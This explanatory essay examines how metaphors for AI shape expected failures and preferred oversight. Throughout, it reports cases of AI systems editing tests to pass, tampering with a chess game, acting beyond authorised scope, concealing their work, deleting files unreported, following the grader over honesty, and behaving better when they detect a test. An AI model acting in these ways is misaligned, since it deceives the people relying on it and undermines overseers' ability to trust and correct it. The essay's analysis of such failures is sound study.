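# How everyday metaphors for AI shape the failures people expect

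## What a metaphor does and how AI systems can fail

Metaphors help people make sense of artificial intelligence (AI) by comparing it to something else, such as a tool, a servant, an oracle, a substitute for the human mind or an agent. Few of the people who use AI, or who vote on how to regulate it, know how developers build it, so they reason from things they do know. These comparisons also suggest how AI might go wrong. Hammers hurt people when swung carelessly and employees sometimes steal, so someone who pictures AI as a hammer may worry about different failures, and want different safeguards, from someone who pictures it as an employee. Researchers in linguistics, psychology and human–computer interaction have studied parts of this process, but seldom the whole chain from metaphor to feared failure to preferred safeguard.

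A programmer gives an AI coding system a program with a bug in it and a set of automated tests, which are short scripts that run the program and check its output. Some of the tests fail, so the programmer tells the system to make them pass and goes to lunch. The system leaves the bug in place and changes the expected answers in the test files to match the program's wrong output. It then accurately reports that all the tests pass.

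Real AI systems sometimes pass the checks that measure success without completing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) names two common forms among coding systems: changing the tests and writing the expected answers directly into the program.

Someone who thinks of the coding system as a tool will probably blame the programmer for asking for passing tests instead of a working program, or the vendor for shipping a bad product. Someone who thinks of it as a mind is more likely to say that it knew what the programmer wanted and cheated by faking the result. Clearer instructions and locked test files would satisfy the first person, but the second may not want to leave the system unsupervised with anything important.

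Research offers some support for both the tool account and the mind account. EvilGenie, a set of trials reviewed in *Dependency Fabrication*, found more reward hacking where the task was ambiguous or the checks were defective, which fits the tool account. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of how developers reward coding systems, describes a case in which the system acknowledged a constraint and then wrote to the test folder anyway. A better instruction might not have helped in that case, but the mind account assumes a motive that the record does not establish.

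### Metaphors, frames and mental models

In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson set out the best-known modern theory of metaphor. They argued that metaphor is primarily a way of thinking and only secondarily a way of speaking. One of their examples is argument as war. People attack a claim, defend a position, and win or lose. War is the source, the familiar thing through which people understand the target, argument. Parts of the source carry over to parts of the target, so that the other speaker becomes an opponent and a criticism becomes an attack. Conclusions, or entailments, carry over too, for instance that one side has to lose. The metaphor also makes other features of the target easy to overlook, such as that two people who argue are giving each other their time and attention, and may both learn something.

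A metaphor carries over only some features of its source. Calling a chatbot a tool implies that it has a user, a purpose and a maker, and that it does nothing unless someone uses it, but not that it rusts. The tool metaphor does not explain the edited tests well, because the programmer did not ask for the edit and no engineer programmed it in. Comparing the system to a mind suggests that it has knowledge and motives, and draws attention away from the scoring and adjustment that produced the behaviour.

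Lakoff and Johnson argued mainly from everyday speech. Their examples show that people talk in these ways, but not how much such talk affects their judgement. Psychologists later tested this by experiment.

Frames and mental models are both distinct from metaphors. A frame is the choice of which facts to include and emphasise in a description, and it need not involve a metaphor. For example, "nine in ten patients survive" and "one in ten patients die" frame the same operation differently. If readers judge the operation differently as a result, that is a framing effect. A mental model is a person's picture of how something behaves, which they use to predict what it will do. For example, some people picture a thermostat as a kind of tap and turn it to the maximum to warm a cold room faster. This doesn't work with ordinary heating, because the thermostat only sets the temperature at which the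 heating stops.

The metaphor used to describe AI need not match a person's mental model of it. Someone may call AI "just a tool" and still expect it to hold a grudge. An experimenter who swaps one word in a text alters the description but may leave the reader's mental model unchanged.

### Five kinds of failure

The same coding system can illustrate the failures that people might expect from AI.

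| Failure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Harm occurs because a person uses an AI system for a bad purpose | A thief has the system write software that steals passwords |
| Malfunction | A system fails to do its task because of error or lack of ability | The system tries to repair the bug and gets the repair wrong |
| Overreliance | People trust a system's output or judgement more than its reliability warrants | The programmer sees that every test passes and releases the program without reading the changes |
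| Misalignment | A system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended, with no bad purpose on anyone's part | The system edits the tests |
| Loss of control | People can no longer correct, restrain or switch off AI systems | Copies of the system keep running on machines that its owners cannot reach |

Here, a system "pursues" a result if its behaviour keeps tending towards that result as circumstances change, whether or not the system wants anything.

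Misalignment is easy to confuse with malfunction. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, told AI models to win a game against Stockfish, a chess program they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 model tampered with the game's software in 88% of its runs and never won by normal play; Ward describes it editing the file that stored the board. The older o1-preview attempted something similar in 36% of 123 runs. "Nothing malfunctioned," Ward writes, and by the definitions above that is right, since the tampering took skill and it worked. A defender of the tool metaphor can reply that the models were told to win and that the instruction was at fault. That may well be so, but the behaviour was still misaligned, because the definition compares what a system does with what people intended,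 and a careless instruction can make the two differ.

Other events are harder to classify. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. This was not misuse, because the testers had no bad purpose. However, they had deliberately left internet access on, which was their normal practice at the time, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool will focus on those choices. Headline writers instead said that AI agents had gone "rogue". In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*,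 Moody (2026) calls this word an unhelpful anthropomorphism, meaning that it attributes human qualities to something that is not human. Moody does not play down the events, but objects that the word obscures the issues they raise.

A safeguard against one kind of failure may do nothing about another, so it matters which failure people have in mind. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports greater resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to drop its restrictions, and a stricter refusal setting for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Both measures address misuse, but neither would stop a system from editing the tests while working for a well-meaning programmer. For that kind of problem, the overview lists monitoring of everything the model does, including its written reasoning, and an alignment evaluation that can block even internal use of a model.

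### How training produces misalignment

Developers want a coding system that repairs programs. Training one by reinforcement learning takes far too many attempts for an expert to judge each one, so developers score a proxy, which is something a computer can check that usually goes along with a good repair, such as whether the tests pass. The system makes many attempts at a task, an automated grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the system's internal numbers to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Because the adjustment depends only on the score, if an attempt that edits the tests gets full marks, training makes test-editing more likely, just as it would for a real repair.

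Closing that loophole helps, but a system can also learn the wrong thing from a score that was right every time. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two well-known cases. A game-playing system that earned its reward by collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead. A program for detecting pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. Both looked correct in training, because running right led to the coin and the hospital was a good clue to the diagnosis. No training score could distinguish a system that had learned the goal from one that had learned a proxy for it. The difference shows only when the coin is somewhere else or the X-ray comes from an unfamiliar hospital. Nobody would think the pneumonia program had to be malicious or conscious to fail in this way.

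The grader's approval can itself become the proxy. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, call a model a reward-seeker to the extent that it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model is hard to detect because it behaves as its developers intend whenever the grader rewards that behaviour. The researchers therefore tested what a model does when it believes the grader and the developers want different things. They made two copies of a version of o3 from late in a training run that contained no safety training. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then got coding work that they could complete only by breaking an explicit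 promise.

The measure is a subtraction:

gap = (rate of promise-breaking when the grader rewards completion) − (rate when the grader rewards honesty)

The gap is positive for a model that follows the grader and negative for one that follows the leadership, whose preferences are the opposite. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time under the first set of documents and 9% under the second, a gap of 78 percentage points. A version from earlier in the same run broke it 40% and 24% of the time, a gap of 16 points. Before seeing any documents, the late version broke the promise about as often as it did under the first set, so its behaviour changed because it read that the grader rewards honesty. Its honesty seems to have depended on what it expected the grader to reward.

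To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the test correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. The evidence is limited, because the models were intermediate versions without safety training and the researchers confine their claims to the coding environments they tested. They use the word "belief" throughout, but they measure only whether behaviour changes when the documents change, and the result would be the same whether or not the model experiences anything.

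Finished AI products vary widely in how often they game their scoring. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) summarises results from 25 reward-hacking scenarios, published by the safety company Gray Swan in early December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the scoring in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one example, an AI system assigned to free space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and filed no report.

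Low failure rates call for some caution, because they may partly reflect a model's recognition that it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into a shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same change, the previous version's rate went from 57% to 53%. These results come from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

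### One model in two vocabularies

Misalignment led OpenAI to drop GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. The company confirmed the decision on September 28, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the problem in engineering terms. In the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, Jain says the model improved on "laziness" but fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users about the work it had done.

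*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) covers the same decision. It reports that the model tried to hide what it had or had not done and used outside services without asking permission. It gives no separate instance of cheating, so "cheated" in the headline is the writer's interpretation. Neither the Milwaukee Sun nor Gangwar gives a rate for any of this behaviour, so readers have little besides the wording to judge it by. "Lied" suggests a person with something to hide, while "scope and authorization" could describe a contractor or software with the wrong permissions.

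Five metaphors cover most of the range between those descriptions. A tool does what its user makes it do. A servant carries out someone else's orders. An oracle answers questions from knowledge that the person asking cannot easily check. A substitute mind is an artificial brain or person that thinks as humans do and can take their place. An agent pursues goals over many steps and chooses its own actions. The software industry also uses "agent" as a technical term for products that carry out long tasks, so the word is not always a metaphor.

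Does the metaphor people hold for AI affect whether they expect humans to misuse the system or the system itself to be misaligned? Does it also affect how much oversight they want, through testing, monitoring, human approval, audits or law?

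## What each metaphor implies about failure and oversight

### Tools and servants

A hammer has no goals, so if AI is a tool, every goal belongs to a person. Harm comes from malicious or careless users, or from defects, and the warning signs are a tool that breaks or a user who should not have one. The AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson gives the usual rule for blame in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010): the operator is responsible for damage unless bad manufacturing caused it, in which case the maker may be. The matching oversight includes familiar measures such as testing before sale, instructions, and limits on who may buy dangerous models. But someone who thinks of AI as a tool has no reason to look for cases where a system without defects, used by a well-meaning person, does something neither the user nor the maker wanted.

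In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) attacked a popular form of this reasoning, which held that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put in, and that people can therefore always step in and correct it. His counterexample was a program that played draughts. It scored moves by adding up weighted quantities, such as the number of pieces and how freely they could move. It periodically stopped playing to work out which weights best fitted the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer, who had supplied the procedure for changing the weights but had not chosen the resulting strategy.

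A servant, unlike a hammer, understands instructions and might disobey them. Writers disagree about whether an artificial servant could have goals of its own. In "Robots Should Be Slaves", Bryson argues that all of a robot's goals come from people, who either set them directly or decide how the robot acquires its intelligence. Bryson uses "slaves" to mean owned servants, not owned people. Bryson later told the podcast *Imaginary Worlds*, in the episode "The Robot Uprising", that the title was a mistake because audiences kept thinking of owned people.

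Bryson's main concern is that robots will take the blame for decisions that people made. One example is an unstaffed railway station where a train fails to make its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning. Nobody is there to apologise or find the passengers a taxi, so by cutting staff the company has also reduced its responsibilities. This argument about blame is persuasive, because a company that designs a training procedure can be held responsible for results it did not foresee, much as it would be for a chemical leak. But Bryson also writes that people choose robots' motivations, which the argument does not support. The coin-collecting game showed that people can choose how a system learns without choosing what it learns.

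Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot", imagines servants who develop goals of their own. They are artificial biological beings (Bender 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*), so Bryson (2015), in *clones should not be slaves*, prefers to call them modified clones. A factory sells them as cheap workers. Occasionally a robot throws down what it is holding and gnashes its teeth. The managers call this a cramp, blame a flaw in the mechanism and scrap the robot, while Helena, a visitor who pities the robots, takes it for a sign of a soul. At Helena's urging, a scientist later makes some robots more like people. The robots revolt and kill every human except one.

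People who expect this kind of servant will watch for defiance and want the means to put down a revolt, while those who expect Bryson's kind will concentrate on the owner's orders. Neither group is prepared for a system that shows no defiance and still misses the point of an order. Wiener doubted that a perfect servant was possible, because owners want a slave who is both intelligent and completely obedient, and the two qualities do not go together. He suggested that a clever Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman must often have ended up directing his master.

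### Oracles, minds and agents

Comparing AI to an oracle suggests that the failures to expect are error and overreliance. In Herodotus's *Histories*, King Croesus of Lydia asks the oracle at Delphi whether to attack Persia and is told that if he does, he will destroy a great empire. He attacks and destroys his own. All the goals in the story are Croesus's, the oracle's answer is true, and he is to blame for hearing in it what he hoped to hear. The matching safeguards are second opinions, requests for evidence and a human who makes the final decision.

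AI researchers also use "oracle" in a narrower sense, for a very capable system whose makers confine it to answering questions. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists the problems that the philosopher Nick Bostrom found with such systems in *Superintelligence* (2014). An oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy questions or simplify the world to make it easier to predict, and someone could misuse even a safe oracle.

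A commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a 2012 post about an organisation concerned with AI risk, describes a related danger. A system that selects the predictions most likely to prove correct, and can work out the effects of announcing them, will favour self-fulfilling ones. It might forecast a bank's failure because the forecast would start a run on the bank. Another commenter replied that an oracle concerned only with the current question has no reason to influence later ones. This answers the worry about easy questions but not the one about self-fulfilling predictions. The everyday picture of an oracle suggests neither problem, because the oracle at Delphi was not trying to improve a score for accuracy.

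In the substitute-mind metaphor, AI has humanlike goals of its own. It fails as people do, through malice, prejudice or poor judgement, and it deserves the blame. The natural way to check it is to vet it like a new colleague, with exams, references and a trial period. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell criticises this picture in *The metaphors of artificial intelligence* (*Science*, 2024). In the National Education Policy Center's *AI … Minding Our Language*, Neil Selwyn summarises her argument that the more people presume AI thinks like a human, the more comfortable they are with giving it human rights and responsibilities. Selwyn's examples include organisations that replace human counsellors with chatbots, and credulous reports of software's results in exams and IQ tests.

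This metaphor is particularly misleading about exams. A child who passes a reading test can almost always read other things too, but the pneumonia program passed its test by recognising hospitals. Mitchell's earlier paper, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), points out that researchers name their tests of AI after the human skill they hope to measure, such as question answering, and that headlines then credit the program with the skill. AI systems have become far more capable since 2021, but the objection still holds because it is about what a score proves.

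The substitute-mind metaphor therefore hides failures that have no human counterpart. Mitchell's 2024 article begins with a different comparison, from Terrence Sejnowski, a pioneer of neural networks, who wrote that the arrival of large language models was as if a space alien had appeared that could talk to people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks, concludes that attributing a human-like mind to current systems is not warranted, but that this does not settle whether an artificial system could have a quite different kind of mind. If one did, analogies with familiar behaviour would be a poor guide to that mind.

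An agent need not think like a person, and it often works towards a goal someone else has set. Economists have long studied the trouble this causes between people, which they call the principal–agent problem. A house seller wants the best price, but the estate agent, who gets only a small share of each extra pound, may prefer a quick sale, and the seller cannot watch every phone call. The warning signs are steps the agent had no authority to take or did not report. The usual safeguards are limited permissions, records, approval for important decisions and the power to dismiss the agent.

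Of the five metaphors, the agent metaphor comes closest to describing misalignment, because it leads people to expect an AI's goals to differ from those of whoever it acts for. But an estate agent already wants an easy commission before meeting the seller, so someone who thinks of AI this way has no reason to ask where its goals came from or what its developers did to produce them.

| Metaphor | Whose goals | Where failure comes from | Warning sign | Who is to blame | Oversight that follows | What it hides |
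|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The user's | Bad or careless use, defects | Breakdowns, unsuitable users | User or maker | Product testing, limits on access | Misalignment |
| Servant | The owner's, or its own if it rebels | Bad orders, revolt | Defiance | Owner, or the rebel | Clear orders, means of restraint | Misalignment without defiance |
| Oracle | The asker's | False or misread answers | Answers that nobody can check | Whoever believed too readily | Second opinions, human decisions | Answers that change the world, and harm from actions |
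| Substitute mind | Its own, of a human kind | Malice, prejudice, poor judgement | Signs of bad character | The system | Exams, trial periods, punishment | Failures with no human counterpart |
| Agent | Its own, or ones that someone delegated to it | Goals that differ from the principal's | Unauthorised or unreported steps | Principal and agent | Limited permissions, monitoring, approval, a way to stop it | How training produced its goals |

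The entries follow from common knowledge about hammers, servants and so on, not from findings about what people who use these metaphors expect. The servant row shows that one metaphor can support two quite different sets of conclusions.

How the programmer responds to finding the edited test files after lunch depends on the metaphor. A programmer who thinks of the system as a tool rereads the instruction and sees that it asked for passing tests. One who thinks of it as a servant checks whether it broke an order, finds that it did not, and orders it never to touch the tests. One who thinks of it as an oracle examines its report. It was true that all the tests passed, but the programmer, like Croesus, mistook a true answer for the answer to a different question. A programmer who thinks of the system as a mind wants to know why it cheated and what else it has lied about. One who thinks of it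 as an agent checks what it had permission to change and removes its access to the test folder.

Removing access is probably the best of these remedies, since it would stop this trick whatever the cause. But if the cause was training that rewarded passing tests, which none of the five investigations would uncover, the system might next write the expected answers directly into the program.

### Genies and trained animals

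Wiener looked to stories about magic for a better comparison. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy makes a broom carry water while his master is away, cannot stop it, and nearly drowns. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man uses a magic talisman to wish for £200, and soon afterwards learns that his son has died in the machinery at work and that the company is offering £200 in consolation. Wiener's industrial version is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want, "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

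Wiener groups these stories with the *Arabian Nights* tale of the fisherman and the genie as examples of literal-minded magic, but they describe different failures. The broom does as it is told and has no instruction to stop. The paw grants the wish by means that nobody would have accepted. The genie is malicious and has vowed to kill the fisherman. In an earlier passage that Vice quotes, Wiener warned of a genie that would not willingly go back into its bottle and might not be well disposed to people, which is closer to *R.U.R.* than to the broom. The apprentice's story also includes a problem of speed, because the boy might have drowned if he had needed to search his master's books for the spell to stop the broom. Wiener argued that people may likewise be unable to correct a machine that works faster than they can follow, even when they have an off switch.

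The genie, understood as a literal-minded servant, correctly shows that a request can lead to harm without malice on either side, as in the chess experiment. But the metaphor places the whole error in the wording of the wish, so the obvious remedy is to word it better. That would not have helped with the coin-collecting game, whose score was correct throughout training. A genie is also literal by nature, whereas an AI system's habits depend on what its training rewarded. Today's failures are not always literal, either. *The Verification Horizon* describes a case in which the system acknowledged the constraint and then broke it.

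Unlike the genie metaphor, the trained animal metaphor shows how rewards can teach the wrong behavior. A dog that gets a biscuit for coming in from the garden may start going out just to come back in. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans became famous for seeming to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans could answer only when he could see a questioner who knew the answer, and that he stopped tapping in response to the questioner's tiny, unconscious movements. Hans's trainer had consistently rewarded correct answers in good faith, and had taught the horse to read people. The pneumonia program learned about hospitals in a similar way.

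The comparison is limited because an AI system can understand things an animal cannot. Hans could react to a questioner's posture but could not read a document about what the questioner planned to reward. The late version of o3 changed its behaviour after training on documents of that kind. An animal also has its appetites before training starts, and usually stays where its trainer can see it. Someone who pictures a dog may therefore underestimate how well a system can adapt to its inspectors. People may also not think of training when they think of animals. Matthijs Maas surveyed 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, and the entry for "animal" covers limited competence, welfare and legal liability.

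In Maas's survey of 55 analogies for AI, the term "reward hacking" appears under only two, "evolutionary process" and "optimization process", and neither is an everyday comparison. This supports the claim that none of the five common metaphors discussed here leads people to expect misalignment from training. Ordinary experience does contain similar failures, though. A hospital with a target for seeing emergency patients within four hours of arrival may keep ambulances waiting outside so that the clock starts later. The practice can spread because it improves the figures, even if nobody there is malicious or confused about what hospitals are for. Maas does list a comparison of AI with markets, bureaucracies and democracies, and notes that it raises questions of alignment and control, but it comes from scholars rather than everyday speech.

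### The tool-versus-agent debate

If trouble comes from systems that pursue goals, one solution is to build only tools. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in the 2012 post about the Singularity Institute. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument. Karnofsky's example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. Both kinds of system begin with the same step, and differ in the second:

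1. Calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given the available data.
2. A tool summarises the calculation for a person, including what A is and what it would probably cause. An agent carries out A.

As long as the two steps are separate in the code, programmers can choose the tool version of step 2. Such a system might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to trick people deliberately, since neither step is an instruction to maximise anything in the world. He thought it was a category error to say that such a program wants something. For the same reason, tools differ from what the researchers called oracles, which he understood as agents that their makers had locked in a box or carefully designed to want to answer helpfully.

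Bostrom's *Superintelligence* places tools alongside oracles and two kinds of system that act, genies and sovereigns. A genie carries out one command and waits for the next, while a sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue some large objective. Gwern reports that Bostrom doubted a lack of goals would keep a tool safe, because a powerful enough search for solutions will turn up dangerous plans by itself. The post *Tools versus agents* gives the crude example of a tool that, when asked how to prevent human suffering, might list killing everybody alongside curing all diseases.

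Karnofsky's point is that nobody would choose the first option. A commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* raised a harder case, in which a plan is so long and complicated that people follow it without understanding why. In such cases, a tool that proposes a bad plan is about as dangerous as an agent that acts on one, and Karnofsky's proposal replaces the risk of misalignment with the risk of overreliance. That is an improvement only if people read the plans.

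Gwern's main argument is that they will not keep reading them, because tools will lose out to agents. Part of this is arithmetic. If everything except the human check gets faster, the check soon takes up most of the time:

largest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ (the share of the original time that the human takes)

If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, better software can at most double its speed. Human checks may also lose their value. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Gwern writes that by about 2007, human errors, including misclicks, were deciding more and more games.

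Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to examine or which experiment to run will learn more than one that has to take whatever it gets. Gwern's short proof is that an agent can always decline to act and simply report, so its options include everything a tool can do, and adding options cannot make the best available result worse. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. The proof also compares agents and tools only on the measure in use. If that measure leaves out the harm from rare disasters, the agent will score higher whether or not it is the better choice. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of disasters may slow the move to agents, but thinks there will always be pressure to make it.

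A systems administrator commenting on Karnofsky's post described the same progression on a smaller scale. The administrator would write a program to answer a question and, once its answers were reliable, let it act with as little human input as possible. Companies have since done much the same with coding systems, which once suggested lines of code and now carry out whole tasks.

In tool mode, the coding system would have shown the edited tests to the programmer as a proposed change. A programmer who read the proposal would have caught the problem, but one who had approved a hundred proposals that morning might have missed it. Karnofsky was therefore right that a company can have a person review a plan before the system acts on it. His proposal assumed, however, that programmers could find the planning and acting steps in the code and see which quantity, P, the system was maximising. Reinforcement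 learning leaves no such lines in the finished program, so developers can withhold permission to act but cannot inspect the system and read off P.

### The case against mind and agent language

Many scholars think that describing AI as a mind or an agent does more harm than good. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Emily Bender and Nanna Inie (2026) argue that phrases such as "the model creates realistic video" present the automated system as being in control and draw attention away from the people who build and use it. Such language, they write, encourages misplaced trust and suits companies that want to sell human-like products without being accountable for the output. They trace the complaint to the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who in 1976 mocked researchers for naming part of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still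 be persuaded that it understood something.

Inie and Bender developed the argument with P. Zukerman in *De-anthropomorphizing "AI"* (2026). According to Glessmer's summary, *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on “De-anthropomorphizing ‘AI’”* (2026), the paper sorts anthropomorphic wording into eight types, from verbs of thinking to job titles such as "tutor", and offers replacements. For example, it replaces "artificial intelligence" with "probabilistic automation" and "ChatGPT assisted students" with "the students used ChatGPT".

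*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) argues that words such as "agent" and "alignment" have a narrow technical meaning and a wider everyday one, and that speakers can benefit from the wider meaning while defending only the narrow one. The paper counts this as strategic even when the speaker does not intend it, as long as the effect is foreseeable. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (So, Cheng and Murthy, 2026) extends the criticism to design, arguing that human-like chat interfaces leave users with little awareness of the social and technical system behind the model.

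*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI with electricity and the internet, and describes it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative. They argue that a system that took commands too literally would fail in minor uses long before anyone trusted it with important ones. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that large models are best seen as cultural and social technologies, like writing, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use knowledge that others have accumulated. They consider it a mistake to treat the models mainly as intelligent agents.

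These critics have a strong point about blame, since "the model lied" does not mention a company, and a court cannot fine a model. But describing AI as an agent does not have to excuse the people responsible for it. Employers generally answer for harm that their employees do in the course of their work, and owners often answer for their dogs, even though employees and dogs act on their own. The critics' objection here is really to agent language that leaves out whoever is responsible for the agent.

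Their case is weaker on prediction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished a design stance, which predicts a thing's behaviour from what its makers built it to do, from an intentional stance, which predicts it from beliefs, desires and goals. Mishra and Henriksen (2026) argue in *The Mirror and the Black Box* that generative AI tempts people to take the intentional stance, although the design stance describes it more accurately. The edited tests suggest otherwise. Developers built the system to repair programs, so the design stance predicts a repaired program. "It works towards passing tests" gives a better prediction, and also suggests what the system will do after someone locks the test folder. The recommended rewording does not help. "The programmer used the system to edit the tests" would be false, because the programmer didn't ask for that. "The company trained a system that edits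 tests" is true and assigns responsibility to the company, as Bender and Inie want, but it still describes the system as editing the tests.

Some talk of goals therefore seems hard to avoid, but the word "goal" explains little by itself. In *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, a reader discussing Bostrom's chapter observed that even Google Maps has a goal of sorts, which is only to arrange the pixels on a screen to show the shortest route. The word is worth using when a system adapts its behaviour to keep reaching the same result, as o3 did in the grader experiment.

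Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about minor uses has some recent support, because OpenAI's tests caught GPT-6.1 Astra before release. But the argument depends on systems behaving the same way in minor and major uses, and Claude Fable 5.2's response to the mention of a benchmark is a reason to doubt that they always will.

### Metaphors in law and policy

Different metaphors bring different laws to mind for lawmakers. In the Institute for Law & AI's survey, Maas sets out what each of 55 analogies emphasises to policymakers. "Product" suggests procurement and product safety rules. These suit malfunction, but they miss risks that arise while a company is still developing a system, before it has any consumers. They also fit poorly with harms to fundamental rights, which, as *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* explains in The Regulatory Review, do not always look like harms to a consumer.

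Calling AI an "agent" draws attention to incentives, incomplete contracts, the harm that several systems might cause by interacting, and the gradual shift of power away from people. A legislator who starts with this metaphor has reason to ask about permissions and supervision as well as defects. "Weapon" brings up the laws of war in military settings, and proliferation, tracing and terrorism in civilian ones. The natural policies would be export controls and limits on who may have the most capable models, which address misuse but do little about a system that goes wrong when authorised people use it. "Tool" raises questions about reliability and engineering, while "mind" raises questions about consciousness and psychology that few regulators have the means to pursue.

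The choice of metaphor can matter even within one field. International lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war, and Maas notes that these comparisons have very different consequences for whether the systems are legal. In a European debate about making robots "electronic persons", Tampere University's *Should robots be electronic persons or slaves?* proposes calling them "e-servants" instead, arguing that rights and responsibilities make no sense for something whose life cannot go better or worse.

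Maas is cautious about how far such influence goes. On Maas's account, an analogy cannot be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose, and several are always available. The survey also records what each analogy emphasises, which is weaker evidence than comparing what lawmakers do after hearing different analogies. Its historical cases are suggestive. They include the claim that the US military's habit of treating the internet as a "space", a domain of war like land or sea, helped bring about a separate Cyber Command, though other causes surely contributed. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, find a similar influence in whole narratives. They read manifestos by people who fear an AI catastrophe, people who want to speed AI up and critics of its present harms, and argue that each story can narrow the range of policies considered.

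In American law, a chatbot maker's liability may depend on whether courts liken the chatbot to a search engine. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for what their users post. If courts accept the comparison, the maker may share some of that protection. If they decide that the chatbot creates its own content, the maker could be liable for whatever it writes, including false statements about real people. In 2023, the US Supreme Court decided two cases that could have settled how Section 230 applies to recommendation algorithms, but its rulings left that question open.

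## Experiments on metaphors for crime, illness and climate

To test whether a metaphor changes people's minds, researchers give them the same facts with different metaphors and compare their answers. These experiments are needed because working out what a metaphor implies, in law or elsewhere, does not show that hearing it changes what people think. The best-known ones are about crime, cancer and climate change.

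### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) first asked 28 people how a city should deal with a real wild beast or a real virus. Those who imagined the beast wanted to hunt it down and cage or kill it, while those who imagined the virus wanted to trace its source, look for a vaccine and teach people better hygiene.

In one experiment, 485 students read a short report about rising crime in Addison, a fictional city. Half read a version that described crime as a wild beast preying on the city, and half read one that described it as a virus infecting the city, with the same crime figures in both. The students then wrote down what Addison should do. Two coders who did not know which version each student had read sorted the answers into enforcement (more police, more jails, longer sentences) and reform (finding root causes, reducing poverty, improving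 schools). Enforcement made up 74% of the answers from students who read about a beast and 56% from those who read about a virus. When the researchers asked the students which part of the report had influenced them most, only 3% named the metaphor, and most named the statistics.

Four online experiments varied the procedure. In the last two, participants chose which issue to investigate further instead of proposing a solution.

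| What readers saw | Enforcement, "beast" | Enforcement, "virus" |
|---|---|---|
| Several metaphorical phrases | 74% | 56% |
| One metaphorical word, in the first sentence | 71% | 54% |
| The word alone, before a report without it | 64% | 65% |
| One word, first sentence, choice of issue to investigate | 40% | 22% |
| One word, last sentence, choice of issue to investigate | 31% | 36% |

A single metaphorical word was enough to influence readers, but only if it described crime and came early in the crime report. Thibodeau and Boroditsky think that an early metaphor affects how people interpret what follows. For example, the report said that the city's "defense systems have weakened", which might suggest an immune system or a broken fence to readers, depending on the metaphor they had already seen.

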